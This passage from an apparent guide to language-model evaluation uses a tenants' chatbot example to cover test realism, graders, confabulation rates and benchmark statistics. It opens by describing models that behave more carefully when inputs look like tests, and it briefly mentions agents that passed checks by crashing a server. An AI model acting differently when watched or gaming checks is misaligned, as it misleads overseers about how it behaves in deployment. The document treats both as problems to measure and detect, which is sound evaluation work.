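A model may also behave differently because its input looks like a test. Benchmark questions often have features that ordinary requests lack, such as tidy wording, lettered options, invented names and a complete set of facts. Training can lead a model to respond in a particular way to those features, for instance more carefully. This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone.

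If the tenants' chatbot is more careful with exam questions than with tenants' messages, the company will overestimate its everyday accuracy. The problem is worse in a test of conduct, such as whether the chatbot refuses to help a landlord harass a tenant, because that test is meant to predict what the chatbot does when nobody is testing it. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't help, because each one gives the chatbot the same sign that it is being tested, so the company would only get a more precise estimate of how it behaves during tests.

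Evaluators can make tests more realistic, for example by basing them on real requests with personal details removed. They can also give the model pairs of inputs that differ only in how much they resemble a test, and check whether its behaviour changes. Both methods depend on evaluators knowing which cues reveal a test, and a model may respond to cues they haven't noticed.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can search it for mentions of being tested. A mention is useful evidence, but its absence proves little, because a model's behaviour can depend on a cue that never appears in its reasoning. Researchers can also look for such signs in the model's internal activity. Keller and colleagues treat it as an open question when either source gives more reliable measurements than the output alone.

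The most direct check of a test's validity is to compare the system's behaviour before and after release, and the Playbook recommends monitoring how measurements in production differ from those in testing. But this comparison is possible only once people are already using the system. Any difference is also hard to interpret, because real users ask different questions from testers, which could change the results on its own.

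## Scoring open-ended answers

After the tenants' chatbot answers a realistic question, the company has to decide whether the answer is right. It can't use an answer key, because good answers to a question about a broken boiler vary too much in wording. An answer can also be partly wrong, for instance if it gives the correct notice period but names a court that doesn't exist.

The same answer can be worded in many ways, which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) call the "Key Problem" in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. A scorer has to recognise when two different wordings mean the same thing, and the best automatic tools for this are language models, the same kind of system being tested. Evaluators can restrict the answers so that a simple program can check them, use a model as the grader anyway, or pay people to grade them.

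### Matching an answer key

In exact matching, a program compares the output with a reference answer and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. This takes little compute, is repeatable, and suits dates, numbers and letters. But if the reference answer is "14 days" and the chatbot writes "two weeks", the program marks a correct answer wrong.

Evaluators often avoid this by turning the question into multiple choice, but then the format affects the score. Biderman and colleagues gave several small models the same science questions in two common formats. One prompt included lettered options. The other contained only the question, and the software checked which answer text the model assigned the highest probability. Adding lettered options raised Mistral-7B's score from 50.1% to 72.4% but lowered Falcon-7B's from 40.2% to 25.9%.

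Older metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE give partial credit by counting the word sequences that an answer shares with a reference text. They tolerate some rewording, but they can also give credit to an answer that contradicts the reference, since "the landlord must give notice" and "the landlord must not give notice" share nearly all their words.

### Running the code or checking the final state

Evaluators can test a program by running it, and they can check an agent's work by inspecting the resulting changes. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), from the model-evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, lists EnterpriseOps-Gym, a test in which agents do office work and the scorer checks the final state of the databases. Any route to the right state counts, so the agent's wording doesn't affect the score. If the tenants' chatbot could book appointments with a lawyer, the company would check the lawyer's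 calendar and ignore how the chatbot phrased its confirmation.

These checks cover only what their author thought of, so the agents in CAISI's tests could pass by crashing a server. The checks can also contain mistakes. Terminal-Bench 4.1, for example, has the same 66 tasks as version 4.0 but updated checking programs.

They also miss false statements that don't affect whether the code runs. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) reports a test of 17 models on 270 coding prompts, some of them about software packages that don't exist. Nearly half of the resulting hallucinations would cause an error when someone installed, imported or compiled the code. In another 43%, the code would compile and run, and the only sign of error would be a false claim.

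### Written rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria with points attached. The tenants' company might award five points for mentioning the deadline to reply to an eviction notice and three for asking to see the lease, and deduct four for naming the wrong authority. A person or a model decides which criteria the answer meets, and the score is the total. Rubrics allow for any wording and give credit for partly correct answers.

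Rubrics also tend to reward length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives both raw and length-adjusted scores for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of 5,000 health conversations, which uses rubrics written by physicians. On the hardest part of the test, the adjustment subtracts 3.92 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. GPT-5.6 Terra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on this part by 34.3 to 31.1 before the adjustment, but Sol led by 33.1 to 32.7 after it.

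Rubrics can miss errors that nobody anticipated. An answer can satisfy the whole rubric and still cite an invented statute. Artificial Analysis addresses this in its version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, a legal AI company. Graders check each piece of work against the source documents, and work with a material hallucination gets no credit even if it meets every criterion.

### Human annotators and their agreement

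Given instructions and enough time, people can score almost anything by giving it a label or a rating, or by saying which of two answers they prefer. The time this takes limits how much they can read. For *HalluHard*, a test of false and unsupported claims, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) had two postgraduates check about 120 claims in ten answers to research questions. This took around ten hours because the postgraduates first had to understand the cited papers.

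Annotators make mistakes and interpret instructions differently. NIST suggests documenting the instructions annotators receive (MS-2.8-002), so that readers can tell what annotators meant by a label such as "false". Evaluators usually have at least two people label the same answers, then measure how much the labels agree.

The simplest measure is the percentage of identical labels, but it can be misleading when one label is rare. Cohen's kappa allows for the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance:

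κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of identical labels, and p_e is the share expected if each annotator assigned labels at random, using each label at their usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two housing lawyers each check the same 100 answers and mark ten as false, but only five answers are on both lists. They agree on those five and on the 85 that neither marked, so p_o is 0.90. They would agree by chance on 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.82 of the answers, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. Despite the 90% agreement, each lawyer marked only half of the answers that the other marked as false. If each had marked 50 answers as false and they had still agreed on 90, kappa would be 0.80.

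Fan and colleagues report agreement only as percentages. Their two annotators agreed on 92.5% of judgements about whether a source supported a claim. If each had judged 80% of the claims unsupported, for example, chance would produce 68% agreement and kappa would be about 0.77.

A low kappa may mean that the instructions are vague or that experts really disagree about the law. Better instructions help only with vagueness. A high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are correct, since two lawyers may have learned the same outdated rule.

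### Model graders

A model grader receives the question, the answer and usually a rubric, a reference answer or search results. Like a human grader, it returns a label, a score or a preference. It can grade thousands of answers in the time an expert needs for a few, so developers now use model graders for much of their testing. Keller and colleagues include among CAISI's open questions when AI systems should test other AI systems and how evaluators can validate a model that acts as judge.

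Graders have some well-known biases. When a grader compares two answers, it may favour the one shown first, so evaluators often run each comparison in both orders. Graders may also score longer answers higher, or text from their own model family.

Model graders also have trouble detecting plausible fabrications. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026), three small OpenAI models judged nearly 100,000 pieces of code containing errors that stronger models had generated. All three caught the error in only 4.6% of the pieces. When the error was an import of an invented package, all three missed it 83.5% of the time, compared with about half the time for other kinds of error. An invented package name can look just like a real one, so a grader has to look it up to tell the difference. The researchers had selected these errors as training material, so graders would probably miss fewer errors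 in ordinary code. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on a panel of graders, since a majority vote can't correct for an error that all of them miss.

### How evaluators measure confabulation

Under MS-2.5-003, organisations review and verify the sources and citations in a system's output before deployment and during monitoring. The Profile lists confabulation as the risk this action addresses, but gives no procedure for the review. The usual method is to split each answer into claims and check them one at a time.

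HalluHard is a detailed example. Its 950 opening questions cover law, research, medicine and coding, and a second model plays a user who asks follow-up questions. Fan and colleagues instruct the model under test to cite a source for its factual claims. For every subject except coding, they then proceed in four steps:

1. A language model extracts individual claims from the answer, each with its cited source.
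2. Another model searches the web for evidence, in up to five rounds, and decides when it has enough.
3. The software fetches the full text of selected pages and PDFs and picks out the most relevant passages.
4. A model grader decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

Both checks are necessary. In one case, a model correctly cited a real paper about SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, but wrongly added that the questions covered time-sensitive knowledge. The questions were chosen to have answers that should not change.

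Such errors are common. On the research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 gave a faulty reference for 38.6% of its claims without web search and 7.0% with it. Web search also reduced the share of claims that the source didn't support, from 83.9% to 29.5%. GPT-5.2-thinking with web search gave a faulty reference for 6.4% of its claims, and the source didn't support 51.6%. An organisation that only checked that each cited source exists when carrying out MS-2.5-003 would therefore miss most of these errors.

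The grader agreed with the human annotators on 97.0% of the judgements about references, but on only 87.9% of those about content, where the models failed most often. An unsupported claim may happen to be true, so the rates of unsupported claims are higher than the rates of false statements.

Evaluators can report the results in two ways:

- rate per claim = failed claims / claims checked
- rate per answer = answers with at least one failed claim / answers checked

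The error rate per claim and the error rate per answer can differ greatly. If 3% of claims are false and each answer contains ten independent claims, about 26% of answers contain a falsehood (1 − 0.97¹⁰). A model can lower its rate per claim by adding safe, obvious statements, while the rate per answer tends to rise with answer length. The tenants' company probably cares more about the rate per answer, since a tenant can lose the flat because of one wrong deadline.

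### Measured rates for recent models

AA-Omniscience consists of short factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined. By December 2026 the lowest rate was 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon.

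A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, came third with 8% because it seldom gave a wrong answer to a question it couldn't get right. Claude Fable 5.2 had the most correct answers, 79%, and the best net score, 67 (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones), but its hallucination rate was over 50% by the firm's definition. About 12% of its answers were therefore wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it did not get right.

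| Model | Tested by | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Artificial Analysis | Wrong answers, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Artificial Analysis | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | about 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | Fan and colleagues | Failed claims (for coding, failed answers) | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | Fan and colleagues | Failed claims (for coding, failed answers) | 38.2% |

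The choice of questions matters as much as the definition. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports errors in 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims and major errors in 4.8% of its responses. For the same model, the news site AIgazine reports rates of 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of responses, citing a later OpenAI system card. Results also vary widely between individual prompts. In *Refusing the Impossible*, 33 of the 270 prompts fooled at least 16 of the 17 models, and ten fooled none.

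OpenAI's more recent tests use prompts chosen for their difficulty. Its August system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), describes three sets: conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations in which users had reported an error, and hard medical, legal and financial questions. A model grader with web access looked for errors. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. OpenAI warns that the rates do not represent ordinary use. The user-reported set may also exaggerate a new model's improvement, because it consists of cases where earlier models had failed. The similar improvement on the other two sets suggests that this selection accounts for little of the gain.

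For some subjects, evaluators have no source to check answers against. *PhantomBench* (2026) avoids this problem by asking about invented concepts, so that any confident description is false. It found that models behave similarly with invented and rare real concepts, which would make the invented ones a good substitute. In a smaller test of 350 short questions, however, Fan and colleagues found that models usually declined to describe invented artworks and papers but guessed about obscure real ones. A good result on invented concepts may therefore overstate how well a model handles obscure facts, such as a town's rent rules.

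### Correcting for a grader's errors

NIST suggests building "measurement error models" for pre-deployment metrics (MS-2.13-001). When a model grades the answers, the simplest error model needs only a sample of those answers that people have also graded.

Suppose a grader flags 12% of the tenants' chatbot's answers as false. Housing lawyers check a sample and find that the grader catches 80% of the false answers and clears 95% of the true ones. The 12% therefore includes some true answers that the grader flagged by mistake, and leaves out some false ones that it missed. If f is the real share of false answers, then

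0.12 = 0.80 × f + (1 − 0.95) × (1 − f)

Solving for f gives

f = (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75 ≈ 0.093

The corrected rate of false answers is about 9.3%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 93 are false, and the grader flags 75 of them. It also flags 45 of the 907 true answers, so more than a third of its 120 flags are mistakes.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model graders and show which way the raw figure is biased. With the error rates in this example, the raw figure is too high when fewer than 20% of answers are false and too low when more are, so uncorrected scores understate the difference between good and bad models.

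The correction assumes that the lawyers are right, which is doubtful if their kappa is only 0.44. It also assumes that the grader is better than chance, meaning that the two percentages add up to more than 100%, and that the sample measures both percentages accurately. A small error in either can change the result considerably. For example, if the grader clears 93% of true answers instead of 95%, the corrected rate drops to 6.8%. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty.

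The hardest assumption to meet is that the grader makes errors at the same rates on the test answers as on the checked sample. Suppose the company updates its chatbot, and the new version's false answers are more convincing, so the grader catches only 60% of them. If the grader again flags 12% of all answers, the real rate of false answers is 12.7%, but if the company reuses the old sample, it will still calculate 9.3% and conclude that nothing has changed.

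Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such shifts in practice. Fiedler measured a grader's quality as the sum of the two percentages minus one, which is the denominator of the correction (0.75 for the tenants' chatbot). A grader based on Gemma 4 scored 0.64 on one model's mathematics answers and 0.67 on another's, close enough for one sample to serve both models. On their biology answers, it scored 0.18 and 0.53. A grader from a different developer, Mistral, showed a similar gap, which suggests that the cause was not a family bias between the Gemma 4 grader and the first model, Gemma 3.

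In the worst case, a correction with a shared sample ranked the better model below the worse one with high confidence. In some of Fiedler's simulations, it was also less accurate than no correction. Fiedler therefore recommends checking the grader on a human-labelled sample from each model before comparing them. For the tenants' company, that means paying the lawyers again when the chatbot changes, which uses up some of the savings from using a model grader.

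## How precise a test score is

The tenants' company writes 198 questions about housing law, and its chatbot answers 80% of them correctly. Even if the lawyers grade every answer perfectly, the score depends partly on chance. The chatbot might have scored 77% or 84% on 198 other questions, or on a second attempt at the same ones. The company has to know how much the score varies in this way before it can tell whether a rival chatbot that scores 83% is better.

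### Standard errors and confidence intervals

If the company repeated its test many times, each time with 198 new questions of the same kind, the scores would scatter around the chatbot's true accuracy on such questions. The standard error is the typical size of that scatter. The company can estimate it from a single test. When each question gets one answer, right or wrong, the formula is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

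where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. Here it gives √(0.8 × 0.2 / 198) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends that developers report the standard error with every score. The score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval, which for the chatbot runs from 74.4% to 85.6%. If many teams ran such tests and calculated their intervals this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

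The error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so the company needs four times as many questions to halve it. An interval of two points either way would take about 1,540 questions.

CAISI, NIST's testing centre, reports standard errors for its own tests. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese model scores 91.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, with a standard error of 2.0 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 87.5% to 95.3%.

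The formula fails when a score is at or near 0% or 100%. In the same assessment, GPT-5.5 solved all 30 problems of a mathematics test, and its score appears as 100.0 ± 0.0. Taken literally, that would mean the model can never fail a problem of this kind, which 30 problems can't show. Likewise, a short safety test with no failures doesn't show that the model can never fail.

Small tests have a milder version of the problem at every score. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which most statistical software includes, or a simple Bayesian interval. For 30 correct answers out of 30, the lower end of both intervals is about 89%.

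### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

A company that runs its test ten times has 1,980 answers, but whether it should use n = 1,980 in the formula depends on what the score is supposed to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of a score. NIST published this report in February as NIST AI 800-3, and it is the agency's main guidance on the statistics of benchmarks.

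Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact questions in the test. Generalised accuracy is its performance on the wider set of similar questions from which the test is a sample. A single average can estimate both, but the uncertainty differs. For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed, so uncertainty comes only from variation in the model's answers. For generalised accuracy, it also comes from which questions were sampled.

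Benchmark accuracy is sometimes all that matters. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the examples of a driving theory test with public questions and important open problems that someone wants solved. The tenants' company is in a different position because tenants will ask their own questions.

To calculate the two errors, the company divides the variance of the answers into two parts. The variance between questions reflects how much the chatbot's chance of success differs from one question to another. The variance within questions reflects how much its answers to the same question change from run to run. With n questions and K runs of each:

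- standard error of benchmark accuracy = √(within / (n × K))
- standard error of generalised accuracy = √(between / n + within / (n × K))

At 80% correct, the two variances always add up to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, but the split can vary. If the chatbot has the same 80% chance on every question, all the variance is within questions. If it always gets 80% of the questions right and always gets the rest wrong, all the variance is between them. The standard errors, in percentage points, are then as follows:

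| How the chatbot answers (198 questions, 10 runs, 80% correct) | Benchmark accuracy | Generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same 80% chance on every question | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Variance split equally between the two sources | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Each question always right or always wrong | 0 | 2.8 |

Treating the 1,980 answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.9 points in every case, which is correct only in the first row. In the last row, the nine extra runs added no new information, so the standard error for generalised accuracy is still that of 198 answers. If the company assumed independence there, it would report an interval of 78.2% to 81.8%, when the correct one is 74.4% to 85.6%.

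The company avoids this mistake by first averaging the ten runs of each question. It then divides the standard deviation of those 198 averages by √198 to get the standard error for generalised accuracy. To get the standard error for benchmark accuracy, it calculates the variance of the ten answers to each question, averages these variances, divides by 1,980 and takes the square root.

Some evaluators instead compare the overall scores of a few complete runs. This captures only the variation within questions, and estimates it imprecisely. In Wang's example of 100 questions and five runs, the variance of this estimate was about 500 times that of an estimate from the individual questions. Wang criticises the original paper on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on fewer than 100 tasks, for basing its confidence intervals only on variation between runs.

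Readers often have to work out which kind of error a published figure is. CAISI gives GLM-5.2's score on a set of 55 mathematics problems as 95.5 ± 1.4. The simple formula gives the same error for 220 independent answers, which would be four per problem. If the four answers to each problem always agreed, the error for generalised accuracy would be 2.8 points.

### Why extra runs do not replace extra items

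In the middle row of the table, a single run gives an error of 2.8 points for generalised accuracy, and ten runs reduce it to 2.1. A hundred runs would reduce it only to 2.0, and further runs could not bring it much lower because they don't reduce the variance between questions. Adding another 198 questions and running the full set ten times would reduce the error to 1.5.

Miller considers a case where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Running the test twice instead of once cuts the variance of the score by a third, and running it six times cuts it by five-ninths. No number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. For multiple-choice tests without written reasoning, evaluators can reach that limit without repeated runs by using the probability that the model gives to the correct option.

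Evaluators sometimes try to remove the variation in a model's answers to the same question by lowering its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses tokens. Miller advises against this because it changes the system under test and can turn a question that the model gets right 60% of the time into one that it always gets right, or a question that it gets right 40% of the time into one that it always gets wrong. The variation within questions then becomes variation between questions, which extra runs can't reduce. On the coding benchmark CRUXEval, Wang found that most of the variation was within questions at a temperature of 0.8 and between questions at 0.2, but the total hardly changed.

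Extra questions also help less when they resemble each other. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may miss every question about it. For an Anthropic model, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points treating the questions as independent and 1.34 points allowing for the shared passages. For MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the error rose from 0.86 to 1.62. The tenants' company would have the same problem if it reworded each question in ten ways. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases.

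### The mixed model

Averaging treats each model's results separately and ignores what other models' answers reveal about the questions. Keller and colleagues propose an alternative, the generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), which is common in medicine and educational testing but rare in AI evaluation. It describes all the answers of all the models with one equation. In its simplest form, the equation is

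ln(p_ij / (1 − p_ij)) = θ_i − d_j, with d_j ~ Normal(0, σ²)

The first part is another form of the formula that Desai and colleagues used to compare benchmarks. Here p_ij is the probability that AI model i, with capability θ_i, correctly answers question j, with difficulty d_j. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. This scale has no upper or lower limit, so adding and subtracting on it never produces a probability above 1 or below 0.

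The last part of the equation treats the questions' difficulties as random draws from a bell curve centred on 0, with width σ. It assumes that the difficulties of questions outside the test, including those nobody has written yet, come from the same curve. Statisticians therefore call d_j a random effect. They call θ_i a fixed effect because the evaluator wants to know about these particular AI models. "Mixed" means that the equation contains both kinds of effect.

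Software finds the capabilities, the difficulties and the width of the curve that best fit the observed answers. It then averages the probability of success over the whole curve to get generalised accuracy. For example, an AI model with θ = 2 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty (d = 0), 98% for an easy one (d = −2) and 50% for a hard one (d = 2). Its average over those three questions is 79%, which is lower than the 88% for the question of average difficulty.

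The fitted equation gives a confidence interval for each accuracy, an estimate of each question's difficulty, and the shares of the variance between and within questions.

CAISI uses a closely related equation to combine scores from different benchmarks. For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) fitted the equation to 35 models and 16 benchmarks. It rescaled the resulting capability estimates so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. The estimates, with 95% intervals, were 1260 ± 28 for GPT-5.5, 800 ± 28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 749 ± 46 for GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI treats the last two as similar. It also used the equation to estimate DeepSeek's score on a full set of hacking challenges from the part that CAISI had run.

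Evaluators can add further levels. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, groups repeated answers within questions, questions within topics and topics within broader domains. Results in one topic then inform the estimates for similar topics, which helps when a single agent task costs hundreds of dollars and a test has fewer than 20 results. But the evaluator has to choose starting assumptions about the parameters and check that the calculation has stabilized.

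### NIST's demonstration on 22 models

Keller and colleagues tried the approach on simulated data and on the answers of 22 leading language models to three benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, BIG-Bench Hard contains a range of difficult reasoning tasks, and Global-MMLU Lite contains general-knowledge questions in several languages.

They compared the GLMM with two simpler methods. The "simple average" divides the standard deviation of the results by √n. The "regression-free" method also uses averages, but takes account of repeated runs and has a separate error calculation for each kind of accuracy. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a web summary of the report, describes the results for GPQA-Diamond:

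| Method | Interval for benchmark accuracy | Interval for generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | Much too wide | Valid, but the widest |
| Regression-free | Valid | Valid and narrower |
| GLMM | Not shown | Narrowest, with more assumptions |

The methods gave very similar accuracies, so an evaluator who wants only a single number gains little from the GLMM. The choice of method matters for deciding which differences between models are real. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, which means that one model was better at these 198 questions, but the evidence didn't show that it would be better at others like them.

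The GLMM also showed that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions. Questions that their writers had labelled as hard for undergraduates, hard for graduates or suitable for experts had nearly the same median difficulty for the models. Different questions may be hard for people and for language models, or the labels may be wrong even for people. Either way, a developer who tests a model only on "expert" questions can't assume that it will do better on questions labelled as easier.

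On BIG-Bench Hard, NIST used the variance shares to distinguish two tasks with nearly the same average score, about 83%. In "Penguins in a Table", models answer word problems about small tables of data. In "Formal Fallacies", they judge whether an argument is logically valid. Models were more consistent across runs of the same question on the penguin task than on the fallacy task, but their success varied more from question to question. Adding runs would therefore improve precision relatively more on the fallacy task, while adding questions would do so on the penguin task.

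According to *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*, a summary by the AI ethics group Future Ethics, Keller and colleagues consider GLMMs most suitable when the benchmark is fairly small, or when the evaluator tests many models or wants to know about item difficulty and sources of variation. The tenants' company has a small test but perhaps only three versions of its chatbot to try on it, so the regression-free method would probably serve it better.

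### What can make the interval misleading

The GLMM's narrower intervals depend on its assumptions. The simple equation gives each AI model a single capability and assumes that the same questions are hard for all models. A chatbot that can recite the statutes but can't add up rent arrears doesn't fit these assumptions. Ai2, a research institute, built BenchMIRT to estimate several capabilities that may contribute to the same answer, using results from 100 models on more than 34,000 questions. The assumption that question difficulty follows a bell curve can also be wrong, for instance if half the questions are trivial and the rest nearly impossible. NIST points out that evaluators can check some of these assumptions, and that a poor fit may reveal a flaw in the benchmark.

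In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested closely related equations under 18,000 simulated conditions based on six real benchmarks. Classical methods of fitting the equations could become unworkable on large benchmarks, and faster methods could produce unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few AI models or when the models' abilities were unevenly spread. AI evaluators often have a few dozen models and thousands of questions, whereas educational testers usually have thousands of students and a few dozen questions.

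A more basic problem for every method is that the formulas for generalised accuracy treat the questions as a random sample from the wider set, but benchmark developers seldom draw one. Without one, the wider set is whatever questions resemble those on the test, and whether they represent the skill of interest is a matter of validity. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that more items can increase precision on the test without supporting any claim about professional work. To support such a claim, an evaluator would sample real tasks by a written rule. For example, the tenants' company could draw its 198 questions at random from messages to a housing advice line, and its interval would then apply to the kind of questions the line receives.

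Even with a perfect sample, the interval covers only the sources of chance included in the calculation. It leaves out contamination, mistakes in the answer key and the grader's systematic errors. It usually also leaves out the effect of how the instructions are worded, although another reasonable wording might have changed the score. According to *A Calibrated Instrument*, Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that the standard errors from typical evaluation procedures are 40 to 60% too small. At that rate, an interval of plus or minus 4 points should be plus or minus about 7 to 10 points.

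An evaluator can include more of these sources by treating them as random too. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) does this for three model graders that rate how appropriate language learners' replies are. On a scale where 1 means no random error, the reliability of the ratings is 0.93 if the three graders represent any capable grader, and 0.98 if the claim concerns only these three. Both figures come from the same ratings, but the higher one supports a narrower claim, much as a small error for benchmark accuracy does.

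### Comparing two models on the same items

Companies often care more about the difference between two scores than about either score, such as when they check whether an update has improved the chatbot. If the two versions were given separate tests, the standard error of the difference would be √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which is larger than the standard error of either score (SE_A or SE_B).

When both versions answer the same questions, the company can use a paired comparison. For each question, it subtracts the old version's result from the new one's, which gives 1, 0 or −1. It then calculates the average of these differences and its standard error, as it would for a score. Questions that both versions get right, or both get wrong, contribute 0, so differences in difficulty between questions largely cancel out.

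Suppose the old version gets 158 of the 198 questions right and the new one 168, a gain of 5.1 percentage points. If we treat the tests as separate, the standard error is 3.8 points and the 95% interval runs from −2.4 to 12.5, so the update might have made the chatbot worse. But if the versions differ on only 18 questions, with the new one right on 14 and the old one on 4, the paired standard error is 2.1 points and the interval runs from 0.9 to 9.2, which is reasonable evidence of an improvement. If the versions instead differed on 50 questions, 30 in favour of the new one and 20 against, the gain would be the same but the interval would again include zero.

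Outsiders need the results for each question to do this calculation. CAISI's scores for GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 on GPQA-Diamond, 95.5 ± 1.5 and 91.4 ± 2.0, differ by 4.1 points, with an unpaired standard error of 2.5. The confidence interval for the difference includes zero, but a paired interval might not. Letting outsiders check this is a practical reason to publish the results for each question, as NIST's draft on benchmarks suggests.

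Extra runs help more here than they do for a single score. Pairing removes most of the variation between questions, so much of what remains is randomness in the answers, which averaging reduces. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that this randomness usually made up most of the remaining variation. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, Wang calculated that two typical models must score 11 points apart for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level, without pairing and with one answer per question. Either pairing or averaging over many runs lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data come entirely from tests of correctness, so the share of variation due to randomness may differ for tests of safety or style.

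*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends reporting an interval for the difference between two models' scores. Readers who only check whether the models' separate intervals overlap can miss a real difference, as the chatbot's update shows. The paper also introduces a software package for such analyses.

Comparing many models also raises the risk of finding differences that are due to chance. With 22 models there are 231 pairs, and if all the models were equally good, about 12 pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level. Evaluators can limit this risk by choosing one baseline in advance and using a stricter test. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) did so when it compared several language models with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers. It used a mixed model with the papers as the random effect, followed by Dunnett's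 test, which corrects for repeated comparisons with the same baseline. It found no evidence that four of the models differed from Gemini. This doesn't show that they are equally good, since a test with too few papers would also find no difference. To support a claim of equivalence, an evaluator must decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit.

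## Reliability: whether the system behaves the same way each time

NIST considers a system reliable if it performs as required without failure. Average accuracy alone doesn't show how close a system comes to this. Suppose one chatbot always gets the same tenth of its questions wrong, all of them about deposits, while another has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly. Both average 90% accuracy. A company could avoid the first chatbot's errors by sending every question about deposits to a lawyer, but it couldn't do the same for the second, whose errors could occur on any question.

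Engineers usually express reliability as a probability, such as the chance that a pump runs for a year without failing. To calculate it, they need a definition of failure, a description of the demands on the system and a limited set of operating conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents lack all three. An agent may reach the right result by breaking a rule, users can ask it for almost anything, and the software around it keeps changing. The researchers therefore measure related behaviour, such as how often repeated runs agree, and leave estimating the classical probability to later work.

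### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Evaluators summarise repeated attempts at a task in two main ways. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With a 90% chance per attempt, at least one success in eight is almost certain, but the chance of eight successes is only 43%. The result also depends on how the failures are spread over the tasks:

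| Chance of success per attempt | Average | At least one success in 8 | 8 successes in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the rest | 90% | over 99.9% | 58% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the middle row, the tasks with an 80% chance of success on each run have a 17% chance of eight successes (0.8⁸), and the average of 100% and 17% is 58%. Evaluators therefore can't calculate pass^k from average accuracy. They have to run each task several times, estimate its pass^k, and average the estimates across tasks.

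Pass@k suits tasks where someone can pick out the successful attempt, for instance by running a program's tests. It also suits measuring the risk from an attacker who can keep asking until a model complies. Pass^k is more useful for the tenants' company. If eight tenants ask the same question about eviction, pass^8 is the chance that all of them get a correct answer.

### Sampling, software and wording

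Some of the variation between attempts is deliberate, because the software draws each token at random. At a temperature T, the probability of drawing token i is

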